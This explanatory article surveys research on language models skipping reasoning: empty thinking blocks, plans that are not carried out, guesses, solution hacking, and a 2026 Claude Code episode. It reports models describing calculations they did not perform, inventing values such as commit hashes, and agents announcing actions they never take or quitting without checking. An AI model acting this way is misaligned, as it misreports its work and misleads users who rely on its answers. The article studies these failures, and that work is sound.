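# Thought-skipping in language models: answers without reasoning, plans that are not carried out, and guesses

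## What it means for a language model to skip its reasoning

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a very large body of text and then on the tasks they want it to do, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. Given a problem with several parts, the model can answer immediately, or it can write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. A rationale is any set of written steps offered to support an answer.

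Thought-skipping means leaving out reasoning that the task calls for. A model may answer with no rationale, state a plan and then answer without carrying it out, or guess and present the guess as a worked-out result. "Thought-skipping" is not an established term, and researchers have studied much the same behaviour under half a dozen other names.

### Why models write out steps

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, produces each token by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers, however hard the problem is. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) blamed this limit for part of the trouble that models had with long sums and with predicting the output of computer code, and proposed a "scratchpad", text that the model writes before its answer. For 29 + 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes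 8, and then gives the answer, 86.

Each line the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. A longer problem therefore gets more computation, and the model can look back at an intermediate result instead of holding it internally. A person can also read the lines and find mistakes. Nye and colleagues gave a large model four examples and had it evaluate polynomials. It got 8.8% right when answering directly and 20.1% right with a scratchpad.

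Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar benefit without any extra training. They put worked examples into the prompt, usually eight, and the model imitated the format. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that showed only answers, the model replied 27. After worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) more than doubled their scores. On the easiest problems, which need a single step, the gain was tiny or negative.

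Two of their control experiments are relevant to skipping. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning steps, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as giving no reasoning. For those models, at least, the steps improved the answer only when they had content and came before it.

Developers have since trained models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write a long chain of thought before answering. These are called reasoning models, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The chain of thought usually sits in a separate part of the output, the thinking block, which the user often does not see. In the usual arrangement, described in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), special tags mark where the reasoning begins and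 ends, and the answer follows.

A missing thinking block may be by design. Some models now use adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model decide for each request whether to think and for how long. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for software developers, a simple factual question may get a reply with no thinking block, while a multistep mathematics problem should trigger deeper reasoning. Developers can adjust how much the model thinks with an "effort" setting. At the highest level the model always thinks, and at the lowest it skips thinking on simple tasks where speed matters most.

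### One problem, three ways of skipping

Suppose a stockroom holds 17 boxes of 24 pens, and 39 of the pens are faulty. The full solution for the number of good pens has two steps, and the second uses the result of the first: 17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369.

Suppose a model is asked to compute 17 × 24 − 39 and replies only "371", an answer without a rationale. The correct answer is 369, but a reader can't tell from the reply where the error occurred. The model might have taken 17 × 24 to be 410, or it might have subtracted 37 instead of 39.

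Suppose the reply is "multiply the boxes by the pens, then subtract the faulty ones, so 371". This is an unexecuted plan: a statement that an operation will be done, followed by an answer (or by nothing) without the operation. The reply contains more information than the bare number, since it shows that the model picked the right operations, but 408 appears nowhere. Because of the word "so", a hurried reader will probably assume that 371 came from carrying out the plan.

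A third reply is "roughly 400 less 40, so 360". It includes some arithmetic and gives a good estimate, but as an answer to the question it is a guess, meaning an answer given without a derivation that rules out the alternatives. This arithmetic does not rule out 359, 369 or 371.

All of these can also end in the correct number. A model can output only "369", or it can state the plan and then give 369 without doing the multiplication. The guess needs slightly more luck. Since 7 × 4 = 28, the product must end in 8, and subtracting 39 then leaves a number ending in 9. The answer is near 360 and ends in 9, so the model outputs 369. Every statement before the answer is true, but 359 fits them just as well and is closer to 360.

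Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) study this kind of success in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* and call it "solution hacking". By their definition, a model hacks a solution when it gets the correct answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning that the problem targets with a shortcut that does not independently establish the answer. Whether a technique counts as a hack depends on its role in the solution. Trying out candidate roots of an equation is legitimate where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility, but recalling one candidate and checking that it satisfies one condition is a hack if other candidates could satisfy it too. Likewise, the last-digit argument in the pens problem would establish the answer in a multiple-choice test where 369 was the only option ending in 9, and Ren and colleagues accept eliminating explicit answer choices as sound reasoning.

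### Right, written, computed

Much confusion about skipped reasoning comes from conflating three questions: whether the answer is right, whether the model wrote the step, and whether it computed the step, meaning that it worked out 408 internally, regardless of what it wrote. People tend to infer one from another, assuming the reasoning was sound because the answer is correct, or that the model did no work because it showed no steps.

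On easy problems, a right answer is often decent evidence of right reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the right answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was correct in 48, and the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. They also read 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor fault such as a calculator error or one missing step, so a wrong answer was poor evidence that the whole approach had failed. I would not assume that right answers are as reliable a sign of right reasoning on harder problems, because Ren and colleagues found that hacked solutions become much more common as difficulty increases.

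A model can also compute a step without writing it down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answered "Austin" without writing "Texas". But researchers found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

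A model can also describe steps it did not carry out. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit, but when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of it. The cosine finding is weaker than the Texas one because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed the calculation.

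Later models can do a fair amount without writing anything down. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. Adding a meaningless string of counting before the answer raised that to 51%, whereas the row of dots in 2022 had not helped. A bare "369" from such a model may well come from a real multiplication, but we can't tell from the reply alone.

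### When leaving out a step does no harm

People who know a subject often skip steps. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, treat this as a mark of expertise. Their example is solving A × B × x × C − D/F = 0 for x. A beginner moves D/F to the other side, then divides by C, by A and by B, writing a new line for each step. An expert divides by all three at once and writes two lines instead of four. A reader who can follow the algebra can fill in the missing lines.

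Whether a model can skip a step and still answer correctly depends on its training. When Liu and colleagues first told a small model, Llama 2, to solve equations of this type in one step fewer than usual, only about 8% of its answers were correct. After repeated rounds of training on its own successful short solutions, the model could produce correct shortened solutions for over 90% of the problems.

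Leaving out a step is an error when the answer depends on work that the model did not do. In the pens example, the model would give a number that looks like the result of multiplying and subtracting without having done the calculation. Leaving out a step is also an error when the reader needs it to check the answer, even if the model did the work correctly. A shopper who wants to know whether there are enough pens needs only the answer, 369, but a clerk who has to sign for the stock also needs to see the 408, which shows that the model used the right number of boxes before subtracting the faulty pens. Neither needs to see 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68.

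Which steps a model may omit depends on the task. For exam problems, Ren and colleagues count a shortcut only if it replaces a step that the problem is meant to test, so guessing an incidental value does not count. Ordinary requests are not designed as tests, so which steps are essential depends on what the reader intends to do with the answer.

### The names in use

These names cover different cases. Liu and colleagues use "step skipping" for something to teach models. "Underthinking" is a fault, which *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) defines as insufficient reasoning that skips essential steps or offers vague justifications, whether or not the answer is correct. "Solution hacking" and "lucky guess" both require a correct answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses "lucky guess" for a correct answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning, and "post-hoc rationalization" where a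 model appears to give its answer first and make up the reasoning afterwards. Other researchers write of skipped thinking, thought leaps or shortcuts. A bare "371" could count as underthinking, but not as a lucky guess or solution hacking.

One case in Ren and colleagues shows how far the definitions can diverge, because the model skipped the intended reasoning but did not guess. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory the problem was meant to require. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product ruled out every other answer.

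Most of these cases fall under the broader category of reasoning failures. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) counts as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness, including performance that looks adequate but is unstable. An answer of 369 that is correct by luck fits this definition, since the same shortcut could easily fail with different numbers of boxes and pens.

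Overthinking is the opposite failure. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes reasoning models that write long, redundant chains of thought even for trivial questions. A model that checks 17 × 24 six different ways before answering wastes time and money, but it has not skipped any reasoning.

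## Answering with no reasoning at all

The simplest way to keep a reasoning model from overthinking a problem like 17 × 24 is to stop it from thinking. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, but models also sometimes skip thinking when nobody asked them to. In both cases, the thinking block before the answer is empty or missing. The model may still reason by writing out its steps in the answer.

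### How a thinking block comes out empty

The tag that closes a thinking block is an ordinary token, so the model gives it some probability at every position. If the model picks it right after the opening tag, the block is empty and the answer begins.

In a 2025 usage note, DeepSeek reported that on "certain queries" its R1 models tended to write an empty thinking block, made up of the opening tag, a blank line and the closing tag, and that this could hurt performance. It gave no figures and no example queries. It recommended forcing every output to begin with the opening tag and a line break, so that the model starts inside an open thinking block. The model could still close the block on the next line, so the fix can make empty blocks rarer but can't rule them out. According to the model card that NVIDIA hosts for the May 2025 update of R1, users no longer needed to force the opening tag.

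A developer can also prevent reasoning by inserting a thinking block that is already closed, so that the model continues with its answer. Commercial services usually offer a setting instead, but its effect varies. In the documentation for its agent software, Docker warns that older OpenAI reasoning models still reason in hidden tokens when the software's thinking budget is set to "none". From GPT-5.6 onwards, "none" disables reasoning.

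Thinking can also disappear as a side effect of another choice. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* gives two examples. On models that let a developer force Claude to call a tool, a forced response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. And if a developer switches thinking on or off partway through a turn, the service disables thinking for that request without returning an error.

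A model may also have reasoned even when its thinking block looks empty. Many Claude models return the block with its text removed and an encrypted copy attached, whereas a model that skips thinking under the adaptive setting returns no block. Each response's usage figures are a better guide than the text to whether the model reasoned. In an example from Anthropic, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens were thinking tokens.

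### Telling a model not to think

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much the thinking block adds to the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They inserted a fake thinking block containing only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and let the model continue. They called this NoThinking, but the name is slightly misleading because the model still wrote a step-by-step solution after the fake block. It skipped the long search, with its false starts and checks, that normally comes first.

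They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A model that gets 3 attempts out of 10 right has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 92%.

With no limit on length, NoThinking matched ordinary thinking on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, regardless of the number of attempts, and used less than a third of the tokens. On the competition mathematics and coding problems, it did worse on a single attempt and caught up only as the number of attempts grew.

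NoThinking looked best under tight token limits. With 700 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, it scored 51.3% and ordinary thinking scored 28.9%. This comparison puts ordinary thinking at a disadvantage, because the researchers forced a model that reached the limit to answer at once, and a model interrupted in the middle of a long search may have little to base an answer on. At around 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking scored higher on single attempts, but NoThinking scored higher with two or more. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, ordinary thinking scored higher on single attempts even under tight limits. Ma and colleagues think this is because removing the thinking block hardly shortened the output there.

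Extra attempts are only useful if something can pick out the correct one. A proof checker does this in theorem proving, where a batch of parallel NoThinking attempts beat ordinary thinking with a seventh of the waiting time. Pass@1 measures accuracy for someone who asks a question once and reads the one answer. By that measure, with no tight limit, NoThinking was worse than ordinary thinking on most of the benchmarks.

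Difficulty also matters. *AdaptThink* (2025) describes a pilot comparison, with a generous limit of 16,000 tokens, in which thinking helped notably only on the hard problems. On difficulty levels 1 to 4, thinking raised the pass rate for fewer than half of the problems.

### Three responses to the same instruction

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, tried the same fake thinking block on QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning. They also told the model to put its final answer immediately after "The final answer is", which left no room for a written solution.

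QwQ-32B answered directly on only some problems ("no thinking", in Zhu and colleagues' terms). On others it started reasoning again, and either wrote a second closing tag before its answer ("explicit thinking") or did not ("implicit thinking"). Zhu and colleagues sorted the outputs by hand and then ran the same problems without the fake block, so each group has its own baseline.

| Benchmark and behaviour | Problems | Accuracy with fake block | Accuracy with normal thinking | Tokens with fake block | Tokens with normal thinking |
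|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no thinking | 948 | 37.8% | 94.1% | 35 | 5,049 |
| GSM8K, explicit thinking | 296 | 96.4% | 95.6% | 3,505 | 5,197 |
| GSM8K, implicit thinking | 75 | 92.0% | 94.7% | 4,037 | 7,583 |
| MATH500, no thinking | 118 | 52.5% | 99.2% | 29 | 5,714 |
| MATH500, explicit thinking | 379 | 97.6% | 95.8% | 9,296 | 10,788 |
| MATH500, implicit thinking | 3 | 100% | 100% | 710 | 3,965 |

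The "no thinking" rows are the clearest evidence in this section that skipping reasoning can make a model much less accurate. The model solved nearly all of these problems with normal thinking but got most of them wrong when it answered in about 35 tokens.

The model skipped reasoning more often on easier problems (72% of GSM8K against 24% of MATH500), but whether it skipped was a poor guide to whether it could manage without reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the closing tag at the end of the fake block. This averaged 78% on problems the model then answered directly and about 70% on the others. Direct answers were more often correct when this probability was higher.

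Many of the wrong answers were close. In one problem, 10 litres of orange drink (two-thirds water) are to be added to 15 litres of pineapple drink (three-fifths water), but one litre of the orange drink spills first. The mixture contains 9 + 6 = 15 litres of water, and the model answered 16. Leaving out the spill gives 15.67, which rounds to 16, so that may have been the error. In another problem, the correct point on a curve was (15, −29) and the model answered (15, −23).

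Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting a model to skip thinking can save tokens without necessarily reducing accuracy. The table supports this only for problems on which the model reasoned despite the instruction, and accuracy fell sharply when it did skip the reasoning.

This may not contradict the NoThinking result, because the two experiments removed different things. Ma and colleagues removed the thinking block but kept the written solution, while Zhu and colleagues asked models to leave out the solution too. The models were also trained differently, so the written solution may not explain the whole difference in results. But a model that works out 17 × 24 = 408 in its answer has still done that step, even if its thinking block is empty.

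### Cutting the reasoning short

Some methods save tokens by stopping the model's thinking partway. One of them, DEER, prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes "Wait", and ends the thinking if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. Another, DynaSoR, prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and ends the thinking once the answers agree. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of these methods in which the software then inserts the closing tag, ‹/think›, and the model is supposed to move on to its answer.

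Two of the four models often failed to do so. QwQ-32B carried on reasoning in the answer, and later wrote a second closing tag, in 34% of cases with DEER and 23% with DynaSoR, averaged over five benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the rates were 16% and 28%. For Qwen3-14B and the smallest R1-Distill model, they were all below 3%. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the two 14-billion-parameter models behaved quite differently.

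The text before the second tag looked like ordinary reasoning. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the answers in which R1-Distill-14B resumed reasoning under DEER had a median of 4,674 tokens before the second tag, including 22 uses of "Wait", and 463 tokens after it. The text before the second tag tended to be longer when the early stop had removed more reasoning. On MATH problems with the same model and method, Koh and colleagues found that the model never resumed reasoning when it had ended its own thinking, but did so about 40% of the time when the early stop had removed more than nine-tenths of its reasoning.

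Making the model pay more attention to the inserted tag suppressed most of the resumed reasoning. On the 99 MATH problems where R1-Distill-14B had resumed reasoning, the change reduced the rate of resumption to 19%. Accuracy on those problems also fell, from 92% to 80%, so some of the resumed reasoning was probably useful. Accuracy on the other MATH problems rose slightly, so the overall score hardly changed.

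The length of the thinking block understates how much reasoning these outputs contain, because much of the reasoning had moved into the answer.

### How effort settings work

With adaptive thinking, the developer's main control is the effort level. Anthropic writes the effort value into the prompt, so it works more like an instruction than a switch. The company calls it "soft guidance". The only hard limit is a separate cap on total tokens.

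At medium effort, Claude may still skip thinking on simple queries. At high effort, the default on most models, it thinks on most requests that would benefit from it. The two levels above that are "xhigh" and "max". A developer can also add "Please think hard before responding." to the end of a message, although Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording.

Anthropic has promised less over time about how consistently Claude thinks at higher effort levels. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which documents Claude Opus 4.6, describes high effort as "always thinks" in a table but uses "almost always" in the text above it. An earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's guide used "almost always" for high effort and "always" for the two levels above it. The current version doesn't guarantee a thinking block on every request at any level. When Claude is working with tools, it usually does most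 of its reasoning in the first request after a user's message, and it can skip thinking in later requests that only process a tool's output, even at max effort. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

Anthropic's help centre describes thinking on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as "always on at every effort level". The two statements are compatible if "always on" means that the user can't turn thinking off but the model can still skip it on a particular request.

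### Claude Code in spring 2026

The difference between "always" and "almost always" became a practical problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code reads and edits a user's files and runs commands, and a long session can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the current documentation allows the model to skip thinking on most of its requests.

Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default in Claude Code on 9 February 2026, when it launched Opus 4.6. In early March it lowered the default effort from high to medium, and during the same weeks it began hiding the thinking text from users. One of the more detailed complaints that followed was *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), for which benvanik had Claude analyze 6,852 session files and write up the results.

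Much of the thinking text was hidden by then, so the analysis estimated its length from the encrypted signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and roughly 600 after mid-March. The model also read fewer files per edit, 6.6 until 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

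Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, responded to these figures on GitHub and copied the response to the forum Hacker News. Cherny wrote that hiding the thinking text changed only the display, and that this had probably affected the analysis behind the figures. Hiding the text can't explain the drop in February, when it was still visible. Cherny also named adaptive thinking and the lower effort default as changes that would have affected thinking depth. Of these two, only adaptive thinking came early enough to account for the February figures.

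The link between shorter thinking and worse work is less certain. In early March the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five, ten or more, spread over ten projects, so the work changed along with the settings. However, the ratio of reads to edits had already fallen to 2.8 between mid-February and 7 March, a period mostly before that expansion. The analysis documents shorter reasoning, but it can't show how often reasoning was absent, because a turn with no thinking leaves no block to measure.

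In a second comment, bcherny described the transcripts of five sessions whose identifiers a user had sent in. Anthropic's records confirmed that every request had been sent with effort set to high, so the lower default was not the cause. In some turns the model had made up a version number for the programming interface of Stripe, a payments company; part of a commit hash (the code that identifies a saved version of a project); and a list of software packages. Cherny wrote that those turns had "zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny attributed the errors to adaptive thinking giving too little reasoning to certain turns, and the team was investigating.

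These transcripts show that a model at high effort does not always think, but they don't contradict the claim that it "almost always" does. They also don't show how often it skips thinking, because Cherny did not report how many turns the sessions contained or how many turns without reasoning turned out fine. The user had also presumably picked sessions in which something had gone wrong.

It is harder to judge whether the missing reasoning caused the inventions. A model cannot deduce a commit hash by thinking. If thinking helped in the other turns, it may have done so by leading the model to run a command and look the value up. In that case, the missing lookup was the more direct cause. A proper test would run the same requests many times with adaptive thinking on and off and count the invented values, much as Zhu and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems both ways.

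Cherny's workaround was to set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING=1`, which gave the model a fixed reasoning budget on every turn. One user reported that this made a huge difference. Another got similarly poor results with the setting on, including a session in which the model went through a long cycle of correcting itself before it found the answer. That user concluded that disabling adaptive thinking was not the solution.

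Anthropic's official explanation came later in April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- The lower effort default, which the company introduced on 4 March (3 March in Cherny's account) and reversed on 7 April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".
- A bug, active from 26 March to 10 April. Anthropic had meant to clear old thinking once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but the software went on clearing it at every later turn.
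- An instruction to keep answers short, which was live from 16 to 20 April. In one evaluation it cost about 3%.

Adaptive thinking is not on the list. Anthropic did not mention the five transcripts, and the effort default can't explain them. If the sessions took place between 26 March and 10 April, the bug might have contributed, because it left the model without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. But the bug removed reasoning that the model had already written, so it doesn't explain the turns Cherny described, in which the model wrote no reasoning. Nothing else in Anthropic's account explains those turns, and the account does not follow up on Cherny's diagnosis.

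Fortune (2026) reported that people who paid for the Pro version of Cowork, a related Anthropic product, or used Claude's desktop version could not change the default effort setting at the time.

The workaround depends on a fixed thinking budget, which Anthropic is phasing out. Opus 4.6 still accepts one, though the option is deprecated, and Anthropic's service rejects it on Opus 4.7 and nearly all later models. Developers who use those models can raise the effort level or ask for careful thought in the prompt, but neither guarantees a thinking block. They can also log the number of thinking tokens for each response and fact-check any answer that used none.

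## Stating a plan and not carrying it out

A thinking block can run to thousands of words and still lack the calculation that the answer depends on. Similarly, the pens reply stated a plan and then gave 371 without carrying it out.

### How to recognise an unexecuted plan

A reader can check for this failure by finding a sentence that names an operation, working out what kind of result the operation should give, and looking for that result before the answer. If the result is missing and the reply includes no stated change of plan, the plan was not carried out. In the pens reply, multiplying the boxes by the pens should give a total number of pens, but no total appears before 371.

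The check only works for intermediate operations. The subtraction comes last, so its result is the answer itself, and 371 would pass as that result even if the model never subtracted. The check also needs a specific plan, because a statement like "Let's think about this carefully" names no operation that could be missing. Finally, the check covers only what the model wrote, and the model may have worked out 408 internally.

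Carrying out a plan wrongly is a different failure. If the reply is "17 × 24 = 418, and 418 − 39 = 379", it shows both results, and a reader can find the error in the multiplication. A model can also change its plan openly: "I'll multiply 17 by 24. Actually, 17 × 25 = 425 is easier, and taking off 17 gives 408." The model never does the multiplication it announced, but it still produces the number that the next step needs.

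### Missing steps in 2023

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes an early count of missing steps. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 100 GSM8K problems, adding "Let's think step by step" to each, a common way at the time to get a chain of thought. Of the 46 wrong answers, 27 came from misunderstanding the problem, 12 from leaving out a step and 7 from miscalculating.

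To reduce missing steps in the model's reasoning, "Plan-and-Solve Prompting" replaced the prompt "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. A longer version of the prompt added instructions to extract the relevant quantities and calculate intermediate results.

| Prompt | Wrong answers in 100 problems | Of these, missing step | Accuracy on all of GSM8K | Average accuracy on six mathematics sets |
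|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 46 | 12 | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then carry out | 43 | 10 | 58.2% | 72.9% |
| Longer version | 39 | 7 | 59.3% | 76.7% |

Asking for a plan removed only two of the 12 missing-step errors. The longer prompt removed five, perhaps because it also asked for intermediate results, but a difference of five in 100 problems could be chance. The accuracy gains are more reliable because they were measured on many more problems. The plan seems to have contributed to those gains, because a prompt that asked for quantities and intermediate results but no plan scored 54.8% on GSM8K, slightly below "Let's think step by step".

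In a separate sample, GPT-3 wrote a plan in 90 of 100 outputs when given the shorter planning prompt. We can't tell how often it then failed to carry out the plan, because a missing-step error could also mean that the plan itself lacked the step. Wang and colleagues also classified only wrong answers, so they didn't count skipped steps when the final number was right.

These error shares are weak evidence about current models. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model from the fake-thinking-block experiment, got about 94% of GSM8K right with normal thinking, so it made fewer total errors per 100 problems than GPT-3 made through missing steps alone. The prompt is probably less useful now too, because reasoning models write plans without being told to. But as in 2023, a plan in the output doesn't guarantee a complete solution.

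### Committing to a step too early

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied one mechanism that can lead a model to announce a step it can't carry out, using small models that they trained from scratch. A program generated the training problems, which resembled school word problems but had very easy arithmetic, so that nearly all mistakes would be mistakes of reasoning. Every solution step had the form "Define [quantity] as [letter]", followed by the calculation.

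Here is a small problem of this type. A shop has 4 red pens. It has 3 more blue pens than red ones, and as many green pens as red and blue together. How many green pens does it have? A correct solution has three lines:

- Define red as r; so r = 4.
- Define blue as b; so b = r + 3 = 7.
- Define green as g; so g = r + b = 11.

Suppose the model writes "Define green as g; so g =" after the first line. It needs the number of blue pens, which it hasn't calculated. It can't erase the words, and the format requires a number next, so it writes one. It might write 4 + 3 = 7, using the 3 from the sentence about blue pens, or it might guess.

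This error differs slightly from the one in the 371 reply, where the model gave no value for the operation it announced. Here it gives a value for green but not for blue, which green depends on. Ye and colleagues call this "skipping steps". It was the most common reasoning mistake in their models, and they report that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made it too.

They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for signs of the mistake. Right after the words "Define green as", the probe predicted whether the model was ready to compute green. It was 99% accurate over all quantities, but where the model had made a mistake, it predicted "not ready" about 60% of the time.

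In more than half of the mistakes, the model's internal activity indicated that the step was premature, but only after the model had written the name. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to evaluate many candidate quantities at once before it writes the name, and that its attention can focus on one afterwards. In the other 40% or so, either the internal activity was also wrong or the probe failed to read it.

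Detecting the mistake did not help much by itself. When the probe detected an error, the researchers returned the model to the end of the previous sentence and let it try again, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations (the training problems had at most 15), accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. Each new attempt relied on chance, and even a 99% accurate detector made too many errors over a long solution.

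Training on corrections worked far better. Ye and colleagues inserted false starts into the training solutions. Each false start named a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the proper step. With a 50% chance of a false start at each step, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose from 78% to about 94%, even though the model saw fewer problems in the same total amount of training text. A model trained with a 20% chance of false starts made few of its own, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

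The timing of this training mattered. Averaged over all tests, models trained only on error-free solutions scored 91.8%, and models trained on corrections from the start, at the 20% rate, scored 96.2%. Models given the corrections later through light fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, scored between 85.2% and 92.9%. Retraining the whole model on corrections worked, but it took as much text as the original training.

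Real textbooks don't contain labelled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried a substitute that is easy to make. They took a correct solution, picked a quantity from a later line and inserted it as a false start. In the pens example, the training text would read "Define green as", the marker, and then "Define blue as b". Nobody has to check whether the false start was a real error. Inserting false starts at a 10% rate raised the average to 95.5%, but a 50% rate lowered it to about 75%, far below the result of training with no corrections.

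These 2024 results come from small models and one rigid sentence format. Unlike the models trained on error-free solutions, reasoning models can now recover from a premature statement. They often write "Wait" and revise, so after a premature "green" they can write that they need blue first. I expect this mechanism to matter most where a model has little room to backtrack, such as in a short answer with no thinking block.

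### Separating plans from calculations

To count unexecuted plans in long transcripts, researchers need to distinguish sentences that state a plan from sentences that carry it out. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found categories of this kind without specifying them in advance. They averaged a model's internal activity over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder here is a small network that describes each sentence using a few categories from a short list. A language model then read example sentences and named the categories.

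One of their models was Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Its ten categories include "Stepwise Analysis", for sentences where the model announces the next operation ("Let's break down the question"), and "Calculation Steps", for sentences where it puts numbers into a formula and works out the result. Another model's categories include "Subproblem Specification", for sentences such as "Determine the Reynolds number:".

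These categories suggest a simple measure, the unexecuted share U/P. P is the number of announced operations whose results should appear before the answer, and U is the number of those for which neither the result nor an open change of plan appears. In the 371 reply, P is 1 because only the multiplication is intermediate, and U is also 1, so the share is 100%.

Comparing the number of planning sentences with the number of calculation sentences would not be enough to show whether a model carried out its plans, because a model can announce three operations in one sentence or do calculations it never announced. The sentence labels can also mislead. The most typical sentence in Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's "Performing Calculation Steps" category is "Now, perform the multiplication:", which a count based on labels would record as a calculation although it contains no product. To tell whether the model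 did the multiplication, a person or program still has to look for the product.

Venhoff and colleagues used the categories to study what training adds to a base model (the model before its reasoning training), not to measure this gap. They let the base model write, and where its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they pushed it towards the category the reasoning model was using. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's transcripts.

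They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. If so, a model trained this way that doesn't carry out its plan may often be able to do the calculation but fail to switch from planning to calculating. Their experiment did not test this, and a natural first step would be to measure U/P before and after the training.

A measure of this kind also has to connect each plan to its result. ReasonDiag, a tool from *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), partly does this. It labels each sentence by function, with separate labels for plan generation and active computation, and links each checkable statement to the earlier statements it relies on.

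In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The model gathered facts about one candidate, Roy White, then dropped that line of reasoning without making the comparison it needed. A participant in the study noticed because that branch of the diagram led nowhere. The tool's automatic checker tests statements, so it can't flag a line of reasoning that stops without a conclusion. In a test on 13 transcripts, only about 31% of the sentences it did flag contained real errors.

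People may also fail to notice that a plan was not carried out. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users about how they read reasoning transcripts, and one said they first consider whether the model's plan is reasonable. A reader who stopped there would accept the 371 reply, because its plan is reasonable.

### Agents that plan and don't act

Agents such as Claude Code act through tools. The surrounding software usually carries out an action only when the model outputs a tool call, a request in a set format. If the model writes "I'll run the tests now" and ends its turn without making a tool call, no tests run, and the user may wait for results that are not coming. This is easier to check than a missing multiplication because the software's log records every call.

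Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied a broader version of the problem. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and scored 3,908 runs for signs that the model relied on its own reasoning when it should have consulted its environment. They looked for three patterns:

- In "analysis paralysis", the model keeps writing elaborate plans that "often remain unexecuted".
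- In "premature disengagement", it ends the task because it predicts that its solution works, without checking.
- In "rogue actions", it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the result of each.

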